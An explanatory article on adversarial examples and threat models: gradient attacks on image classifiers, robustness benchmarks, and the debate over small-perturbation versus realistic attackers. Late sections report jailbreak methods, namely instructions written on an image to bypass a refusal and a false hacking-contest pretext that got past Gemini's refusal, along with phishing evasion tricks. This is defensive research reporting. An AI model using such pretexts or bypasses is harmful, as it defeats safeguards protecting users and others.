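# Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples as a threat model for AI alignment

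## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that a person or a search process has chosen because it makes a machine-learning system fail. In the best-known cases, an image classifier that is almost always right gives a confident wrong label after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the systematic study of this effect to independent work by two groups, both published in 2013. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated it as a security problem and showed how to get malicious inputs past several kinds of trained classifier. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

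Most research since then has allowed the attacker only tiny changes to an existing input. Some researchers in computer security, and some in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), object that a system can fail on inputs far from any its designers had. The dispute is about the right threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and who moves first. Both sides use the same basic tools, most of which were developed for image classifiers.

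### How a search finds a failing input

A classifier is a function that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For a digital image, the input is a sequence of numbers, one brightness value for each colour at each pixel. CIFAR-10, the field's usual test dataset, contains small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each image is 3,072 numbers. It has ten labels, such as "cat" and "truck". A neural network turns an image's numbers into ten scores and outputs the label with the highest score. Another function, the loss, measures how far the scores are from favouring the correct label. It is close to zero when the network gives that label high confidence and grows as confidence moves to other labels.

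Training lowers a network's loss by using the gradient, which shows whether the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly, and how steeply. Each of many thousands of training steps adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels instead, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Anyone who can train a model in this way can also attack it, as a computer security researcher pointed out in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the talk's example, a leading classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people can barely detect, it labelled the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence.

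The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which replaces an image x with

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

where L is the loss, y the correct label and ε the size of the step. The method ignores how steep each slope is. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, it uses the gradient only to decide whether each pixel should get brighter or darker, and then shifts all of them at once, which makes it fast but not especially strong. Projected gradient descent, the stronger attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field, takes many smaller steps. After each one it moves any pixel that has strayed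 too far from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small shifts can matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction helps, the score moves by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with n even though each number changes by only ε. On a CIFAR-10 image, moving all 3,072 numbers by 8 brightness levels out of 255 shifts such a score about as much as moving 96 of them across their full range. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel.

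### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to a given input. Enforcing it requires measuring the size of a change as a single number, which researchers do with a norm. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change to any one number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

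An image of four grey pixels might have brightness values of 100, 120, 130 and 90 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 8, up or down depending on the gradient, might end with 108, 112, 138 and 98. The L∞ size of this change is 8, and its L2 size is √(4 × 64) = 16. Another attacker raises only the first pixel, from 100 to 116. The L2 size of this change is again 16, but its L∞ size is also 16. Both changes are within an L2 budget of 16, but only the fainter change, spread over the whole image, is within an L∞ budget of 8.

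Papers usually rescale brightness to between 0 and 1, so a shift of 8 levels becomes 8/255. The standard budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took these from the public ranking RobustBench. The two budgets are not equivalent, since shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

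### The standard attack and its score

A norm-bounded attack looks for the worst change that the budget allows. For an input x with correct label y, it tries to solve

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

or in words: among all changes δ whose norm is at most ε, find the one that raises the loss most. The tester does this for each of N test inputs and reports the share that the classifier f still labels correctly, a figure that usually goes by the name of robust accuracy:

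$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\big]$$

The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 75.28% under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best undefended model correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered images.

Robust accuracy takes the worst case around each test image but averages over the images, so it is not a worst-case guarantee for the model, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If robust accuracy is 75%, an attacker given a random test image succeeds 25% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the starting image can pick from that 25% and succeed every time.

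Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. Finding the worst-case perturbation within the budget is intractable for networks of realistic size, so testers rely on the perturbations their attack finds and count the model as robust on every image where the attack fails. Mądry and colleagues reported that one CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under the one-step gradient sign attack and 45.8% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent with the same budget.

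Published papers have contained larger errors than that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which new attacks could get around. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. All but two scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. The security talk describes a published defence for which following the gradient made the classifier more accurate. The speaker reversed the direction of the search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

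### The parts of a threat model

A robustness score means little unless the reader knows which attacker it was measured against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a defence without such a description is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Attackers can have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. A maker of antivirus software, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

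A white-box attacker knows the complete model, including its parameters and any defence built into it, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against a seven-step attack that used the network's own gradients, and 64.2% when the attacker had to prepare the images on a separately trained copy. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks, and because security engineers have long assumed that the design of a defence will leak. Carlini and colleagues add that the attack must also be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. They see very limited value in testing only against off-the-shelf attacks.

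The perturbation budget is a limit on the attacker's capabilities. Its justification is that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the original label stays correct and nobody has to check it. The budget also determines which attacks can refute a claim of robustness. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change does not refute the claim, though it may reveal something important about the system.

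Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect samples of the attacker's output and train on them. The usual rules are harder on the defender, who publishes a model that the attacker can then study at leisure.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

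Two families of defence have held up better than the rest. Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop: at each step the current network comes under attack, and the parameters then move so as to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a nested problem, in which training minimizes over the parameters what the attack maximizes over the changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

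The method again only approximates the inner maximum, so it gives no guarantee of robustness, and training against a weak attack can teach the network to resist only that attack.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input. One method limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, so the winning label's lead over the runner-up gives a radius within which the label cannot change. Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and its proofs hold only with high probability. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported 49% certified accuracy with smoothing at an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026)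 used the first method and reported 81.7% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, but 55.8% at three times that radius.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier mislabels an image, it can be certified to give the same wrong label to every image within the certified radius. The certificate guarantees nothing about images outside that radius.

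### Dropping the budget

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, set out formally what changes when the radius goes. Their definitions use an oracle o, which stands for human judgement and supplies the ground-truth label of any image in a set O, roughly the images that look real to people. The classifier is f and the test set is T. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

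$$A_p = \{x \in O \;:\; \exists\, x' \in T,\; \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$A_u = \{x \in O \;:\; o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

An image is in A_p if it lies within ε of a test image that the classifier labels correctly and has the same true label as that test image, but gets a different label from the classifier. An image is in A_u if it has a true label and the classifier gives it a different one. Every perturbation-based example is therefore also an unrestricted one, but some unrestricted examples are not perturbation-based. For example, a new photograph of a cat that the classifier labels as a dog is in A_u, even if it is too far from every test image to be in A_p for any small ε.

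The definition of A_u involves no attacker, so the set includes ordinary mistakes on ordinary photographs as well as anything an adversary might construct. This differs somewhat from the usual idea of an adversarial example as an input chosen to cause a failure. A_u is probably best read as the set from which an attacker, or any other search process, can choose. Testing on this larger set also takes more work, because the tester can take the true label as given near a labelled test image, but someone has to supply it elsewhere in A_u.

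Semantic adversarial examples fall between the two in the freedom they give the attacker. The attacker changes something meaningful, such as colour, pose, lighting or a facial attribute, but leaves intact whatever determines the correct label. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign manufactured from scratch, with a different font or a smaller size, that any driver would still recognize. Changes that look modest to a person are often very large when measured by a norm. Dimming a photograph by a fifth lowers a pixel value of 200 to 160, a change five times the standard L∞ budget. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, is for most images a large change in any of these norms. All semantic examples with a clear correct answer lie in A_u, and a few, such as a very slight dimming, also lie in A_p.

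Researchers disagree about how much of A_u they should worry about. Defenders of the small-perturbation setting accept that it is artificial but value it because it is precise enough to measure progress. Others take a security position, best known from Gilmer and colleagues, and would set the limits by what real attackers can and would do. Some alignment researchers would not limit the input at all and would count any failure that a competent attacker or optimizer could cause.

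## The case for studying small perturbations

Few researchers who study small perturbations believe that real attackers keep to a perturbation budget. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow and Aleksander Mądry, called this threat model "highly limited" but still recommended working on it. They argued that its precise definition helps researchers build strong, principled defences, and that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

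### What a perturbation budget makes possible

A small change to an image leaves its correct label the same, so a computer can score the test without human help. Adversarial training also depends on this, because it needs a correct label for every altered image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million computer-generated images, which they altered with a ten-step attack. Each altered image kept the label of the image it came from, and people could not have checked labels at anything like that scale.

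The budget also gives every network a true robust accuracy, which researchers can bound from above and below. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) explains that an attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might break more images. Certificates give a lower bound, because a network may be stable on images for which nobody can prove it. The two methods still produce very different figures. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the top CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack, while a network from Hu and colleagues is certified on 55.8% of images at a slightly smaller radius. These figures come from different networks, so they do not bracket a single true value. The leaderboard leaves certificates out because they often understate robustness considerably.

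Croce and colleagues designed the leaderboard to prevent the evaluation errors that had spoiled many earlier results. They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They also exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image, because these features tend to make attacks fail without making the network more robust. If another attack does more damage than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower score. In the 2021 version, these additional attacks had lowered the top three CIFAR-10 scores by at most 0.06 percentage points, which suggests that the measurements had become fairly stable.

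Researchers can quickly test whether a defence against small perturbations works, which is a large practical advantage over most other work on AI safety. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini said he could find out within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked. He doubted that anyone could do the same for a defence of a language model.

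### A research problem without a realistic attacker

To be worth solving, the problem must be important as well as convenient. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), by the AI researcher Catherine Olsson, addresses its importance by separating two reasons for caring about adversarial examples. A real-world threat model describes an attack that somebody might carry out, and people can judge it by asking who would do so and how. An unsolved research problem is something nobody knows how to do even under simplified conditions. Its assumptions may be false in the real world, so long as they make the difficulty easier to study. Olsson observed that machine-learning experts usually know the difference but that journalists and policymakers often miss it.

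Carlini's example of the cat and the guacamole makes sense only as a research problem. He said in the talk that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole and that the attack is "not a real threat", but he considered it important because it points to something fundamental about how machine-learning models behave. On this view, a small perturbation is a proof of concept showing that a network with excellent test results can make a mistake that would be obvious to a five-year-old. Keeping the perturbation small strengthens the demonstration because nobody can excuse the error by saying that the picture was ambiguous or unusual.

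Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for this research that do not depend on a human attacker. First, an attack estimates the worst case, which random testing can easily miss. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, but a search aimed at failures might find it quickly. If a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance. Second, robustness measures a difference between machines and people that ordinary accuracy does not show. On some tasks where models outperform humans, an attack can reduce the models' accuracy to the level of random guessing.

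The same distinction affects what counts as a good result. In *2021 attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) urged researchers who attack models to move on to real systems. But he said he did not care whether a defence was robust, only whether the field learned something new from it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want each paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and want readers to judge it accordingly.

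Some recent work supports the idea that small perturbations are a symptom of a larger problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call them a "warmup problem" for alignment. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including images that resemble no photograph. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image with that confidence as, for example, a cat. They then estimated the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its images vary substantially. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in about 10 such directions. For an undefended network, the set's dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the sampled "cats" looked like noise.

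A set of images that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every possible image. In a simplified model with pixel values between 0 and 1, each direction the set does not cover adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. This squared distance is about 500 for a set with few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072. If a network's "cat" region is this large, a small perturbation is enough to move a photograph of a dog into it.

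Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimension, although none had been trained to lower it. The most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250, but for a few of their classes, the search from random noise produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. This is a correlation, and adversarial training might lower dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms. Still, it is some evidence that improving robustness within the perturbation budget comes with changes in how a network treats images far outside it. Direct tests are needed to determine whether those changes protect against other attacks.

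### The leaderboard in 2026

Bunzel surveyed the 186 defended models on RobustBench in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category alongside the best undefended model on the same dataset. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 labels.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
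| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method for making a trained network more robust. In the main CIFAR-10 category, the attack lowers the leading model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points. On ImageNet, it lowers accuracy by almost 17 points with a perturbation limit half as large.

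The defences also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The leading defended models score 5.9 points lower than the best undefended model on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points lower on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from comparing different network designs. The average defended model trails the best undefended one by 12.0 points in the main CIFAR-10 category and 17.9 on ImageNet, but it trails undefended networks of the same or a similar design by only 7.6 and 8.5 points.

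Progress has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 score with the 8/255 budget was 66.56% in March 2021 and 71.07% for a model from 2023. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and higher scores may exist elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images. It also illustrates how much more training further gains now require, since training the same network for five times as long raised its robust accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97%.

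To predict how far such scaling could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levelled off near 90% robust accuracy. In a small study, they also asked people to label images that had fooled the best network. Extrapolated to the whole test, human accuracy was also about 90%, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. The realistic target is therefore about 90%, some 15 points above the top score. They estimated that reaching it with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best network had used a little over 10²¹. They concluded that the field needed better algorithms and network designs, and an attack that produces only images that still match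 their labels.

The lack of new entries since 2024 is weaker evidence that the problem is hard than the earlier slow rise was. Much of the field has moved to language models, as Rando and colleagues describe, so fewer people may be trying.

### Does every solution have to pass through the easy version?

Many researchers draw a pessimistic conclusion from these scores. Rando and colleagues argue that if the field cannot make progress on carefully defined problems, it has little hope of solving the broader, vaguer one of securing language models. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that the lack of a strong defence on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 may mean making large general-purpose models robust is impractical or impossible.

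Part of this argument is a matter of logic for a classifier that must label every image correctly. The set of perturbation-based examples, A_p, lies inside the set of unrestricted ones, A_u, so a classifier that makes no errors on A_u also makes none on A_p. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient" in this sense.

However, this logic applies to a complete solution, and partial progress can come in a different order. For example, one network that Salvatore and colleagues examined labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Progress on small perturbations can even increase errors on unaltered images. The leading defended CIFAR-10 model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered test images as the best undefended one, and A_u includes those mistakes too.

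The argument also assumes that the attacker in the harder problem can do everything that the attacker in the easier one can. The usual norm-bounded attacker has white-box access and can set each pixel exactly. Somebody trying to get malware past a commercial detector may not know the model or which features of a file it uses, and may have almost no chance to test inputs against it. That attacker can change the program a lot as long as it still does its damage, but may be unable to find the precise small change that would fool the detector. A defence could therefore stop this attacker and still fail the white-box test. Carlini and colleagues' "almost certainly" is a reasonable default judgement about typical systems, but it does not follow from the definitions.

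The claim is harder to defend for language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its safeguards, for instance to obtain instructions for making explosives. Rando and colleagues describe the view that preventing jailbreaks could be simpler than classifying images robustly, because some outputs are wrong in every context, whereas a classifier must still label a picture of guacamole "guacamole". A model that never gave such instructions would meet this goal even if it sometimes mistook a cat for guacamole. They reply that the goal is hard to define or test, partly because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

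Developers have made progress on this harder problem without solving the easier one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that they have greatly increased the effort needed to get past their models' safeguards, although attackers can still consistently do it. Rando and colleagues had already accepted that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but they argued that worst-case security had barely improved and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. So the easier problem may not have to be solved first if the aim is to make attacks harder, but the record on small perturbations is more discouraging if the aim is to rule them out.

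The "easy" version may be easy mainly to define. Carlini suggested in his talk that the field may have picked too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model and control over every pixel. An image can have a million continuously adjustable numbers, while a text prompt might have a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary. He thought this might make text much easier to defend, but he worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

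There is an argument for studying small perturbations even if they are not a special case of a broader problem. The problem is precisely defined, with automatic scoring and strong attacks, yet the thousands of papers on it still included many false claims of success. Researchers working on a vaguer problem, with weaker attacks and no agreed score, should expect to make more. Rando and colleagues therefore recommend finding similarly precise problems for language models. They mention, for example, letting the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to a request.

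Carlini instead advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not include the whole adversarial-example problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose". This advice is useful only if some worthwhile alignment problems can be solved without first solving the easy version of that problem, small perturbations.

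## The security case for modelling what real attackers can do

Olsson's distinction would settle much of the dispute if every paper on small perturbations were presented as basic research, but many claim to improve security. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues reviewed well over fifty papers that tested defences under the usual perturbation budget, and found that the papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world attack and almost never discussed one at length. They asked only that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons be able to name at least one plausible attacker who would have to follow them.

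### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues looked for such attackers by sorting threat models according to whether the attacker chooses the starting input and what requirements the finished input must meet.

| Kind of input | Starting point | Limit on the finished input |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A random example the attacker did not choose | A person must not be able to tell it from the original |
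| Content-preserving change | A random example the attacker did not choose | It must keep the original's content, such as a particular person's face |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything | It must look or sound genuine to a person |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | It must carry a certain kind of content or do a certain job |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | None |

People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match need a content-preserving change to evade an automated system that compares their stream with the original, so they crop the picture, enlarge the background or film a television screen. Viewers can see the change but don't mind, because they want the stream to stay up. Someone who posts intimate pictures to humiliate a person must also preserve the content, since the victim has to remain recognizable, but the people who see those pictures are not on the attacker's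 side.

Gilmer and colleagues' example of a non-suspicious input is a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds harmless but makes a voice assistant unlock a door or buy something. They acknowledge that this example requires someone to be in the room listening and an assistant that doesn't announce what it is about to do. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any noise. They also describe people banned from a venue who must get past both face-recognition cameras and guards. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real person with an uncovered face.

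Spam and malware are content-constrained, because a spammer has to deliver an advertisement and a malware author needs a program that still does its damage. But both can build the input from scratch, so a defender has no original to measure its distance from. Spammers have long put their text inside specially made images, and malware authors encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone has even more freedom, and can hold anything up to the camera.

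Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would fail if anyone could notice the change to the input, but could not find a compelling example. Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, because they can deny what they did or keep doing it for longer. But an attacker who cannot make an unnoticeable change can usually make a noticeable one or start from a different input.

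### One pixel and a stop sign

Even if such an attacker turned up, a perturbation budget would describe the attack badly. In a 32-by-32 image where a dark grey area (brightness 40) meets a light grey area (brightness 220) along a vertical edge, the same barely visible one-pixel shift changes every pixel along that edge by 180 levels, more than 22 times the standard L∞ budget. The L2 size of the change is about 6.9, nearly 14 times the standard L2 budget.

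A larger L2 budget does not solve the problem, because a budget large enough to include the one-pixel shift also includes changes that anyone would see. Two altered images can be equally far from the original in L2 even if one looks almost unchanged and the other is obviously damaged.

The most common real-world example in the papers under review was probably the stop sign, which an attacker changes slightly so that a self-driving car fails to recognize it. Gilmer and colleagues asked what someone who wanted cars to crash would actually do. They could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and is certain to keep the classifier from seeing a stop sign. A subtle sticker takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. Signs also blow over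 without any attacker, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, and once it can, hiding a sign from the classifier achieves much less.

Later tests on real cars support the doubts about stickers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published methods for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. They prepared the attacks on publicly available classifiers, since a real attacker would not normally have the manufacturer's. Only two of 30 combinations of sign, method, classifier and car worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, at least one attack worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

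Part of the explanation is the cars' memory rather than the robustness of their classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that the cars commonly remember a sign from when they detect it until they pass it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack succeeds at least once 65% of the time. The stop-sign argument is therefore weaker against false signs than hidden ones, although an attacker may find it easier to use an ordinary printed sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shops already sell T-shirts with speed-limit signs on them.

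### Guess and check

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable. If the model gets a fraction e of inputs wrong, the attacker needs 1/e attempts on average, and can then reuse the failing input until somebody fixes the model.

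Some defences that look like progress make systems easier to attack by guessing. An attacker who tries unaltered images until one is misclassified needs about 16 attempts against the leading defended CIFAR-10 model, compared with about 200 against the best undefended one, because the defended model makes many more mistakes on such images. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence that raises test error should be considered to make a system less secure unless its designers can show why the trade-off is worthwhile.

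Slightly more inventive guessing works even better. They took the strongest defence of the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and drew a line at a random angle across each image. People can still read the digit. The attack used no knowledge of the network and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. They also collected pictures that people had posted on Twitter after fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

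Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. Test error is an average over typical inputs, while an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, whether they recur and whether the same input fools many models. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow helped invent, produces only a tiny share of all possible images, yet nearly every one fools an undefended network. Random guessing also becomes impractical when errors are rare enough. Gilmer and others had earlier studied an artificial dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model with a test error below one in 100 million. Random guessing would have taken more than 100 million attempts on average to find one.

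Goodfellow proposed estimating how often a system will face an attack and choosing the model accordingly. In the paper's example, one defended model beats an undefended one only if the attack occurs at least 7.1% of the time. The threshold is almost the same for the leading CIFAR-10 models. If the standard L∞ attack always defeats the undefended model, the defended one has higher overall accuracy once more than about 7% of inputs come from that attack. More than 7% of a spam filter's inputs could be hostile, but almost none would come from that attack.

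### What attackers have been doing

Records of real attacks can help show whether the usual rules are unrealistic. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system passed human analysts 9,174 pages that it could not confidently classify. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, until they had 100 possible adversarial examples. Attackers had blurred the logo on 23 of the 100 pages, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

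The sample includes only pages that left the detector unsure, so an attack that made the detector confidently accept a page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove how these pages were made, and that real attackers may compute gradients after all.

Their account of Facebook's spam defences shows why the model may not be the attacker's main obstacle. Before a classifier evaluates the content of a post, other checks look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check caught them. The check for automation also makes trial and error harder, because it requires many attempts.

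Attackers can use skill in place of computation, but this takes time. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners planned to build copies of the detectors, but decided this would take too many queries and used their knowledge of web code instead. The two of them used 320 queries and finished on the contest's last day, 42 days after it began. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Researchers often measure an attack's effort by counting queries, which would rank the winners' attack as less effort even though it took two people and 30 more days.

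More recent evidence mostly supports this. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted ten ways of disguising text in 386 phishing emails. Putting the text inside an image, an old spammers' trick, and encoding it in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, were both correlated with lower scores from the one spam filter tested, in a single configuration. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft team's test attacks on more than 100 of the company's own AI products. It reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the request came as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image.

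A real attacker has also used guess-and-check against a language model. Google reports that the attacker asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system. When Gemini refused, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got a useful answer, and kept using the same pretext for several weeks.

Incident records support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares 319 publicly reported incidents involving AI companies with 359 papers from four security conferences. More than half of the papers covered adversarial examples, model theft or the poisoning of training data, while adversarial examples and model theft together made up less than 10% of the incidents. However, the incident database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it may miss evasions that go unnoticed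 or are too routine to report, such as spam emails that get past a filter.

### Keeping the research as basic science

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers continue studying small perturbations but present the work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Errors found by solving an optimization problem are still worth removing if possible. Goodfellow added that such research might later matter for security as well. Work that claims to improve security should start from a real system, preferably one that people already attack, and should consider defences outside the model. For example, a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which would help against hidden commands even if the speech recognizer stayed just as fragile.

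Gilmer and colleagues largely agree with defenders of the perturbation budget, such as Olsson and Carlini, that the problem is useful for what it reveals about models. But Gilmer and colleagues would no longer count higher robust accuracy as evidence of better security unless someone can connect it to an attack.

### Attackers who have not appeared yet

Current attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. Attackers use the easiest method that works, so finding many blurred logos shows that blurring works, but reveals little about what the same people would do if it stopped working. Apruzzese and colleagues grant that nobody can rule out more powerful adversaries. Gilmer and colleagues likewise wanted researchers to consider hypothetical future threats, though they favoured realistic ones.

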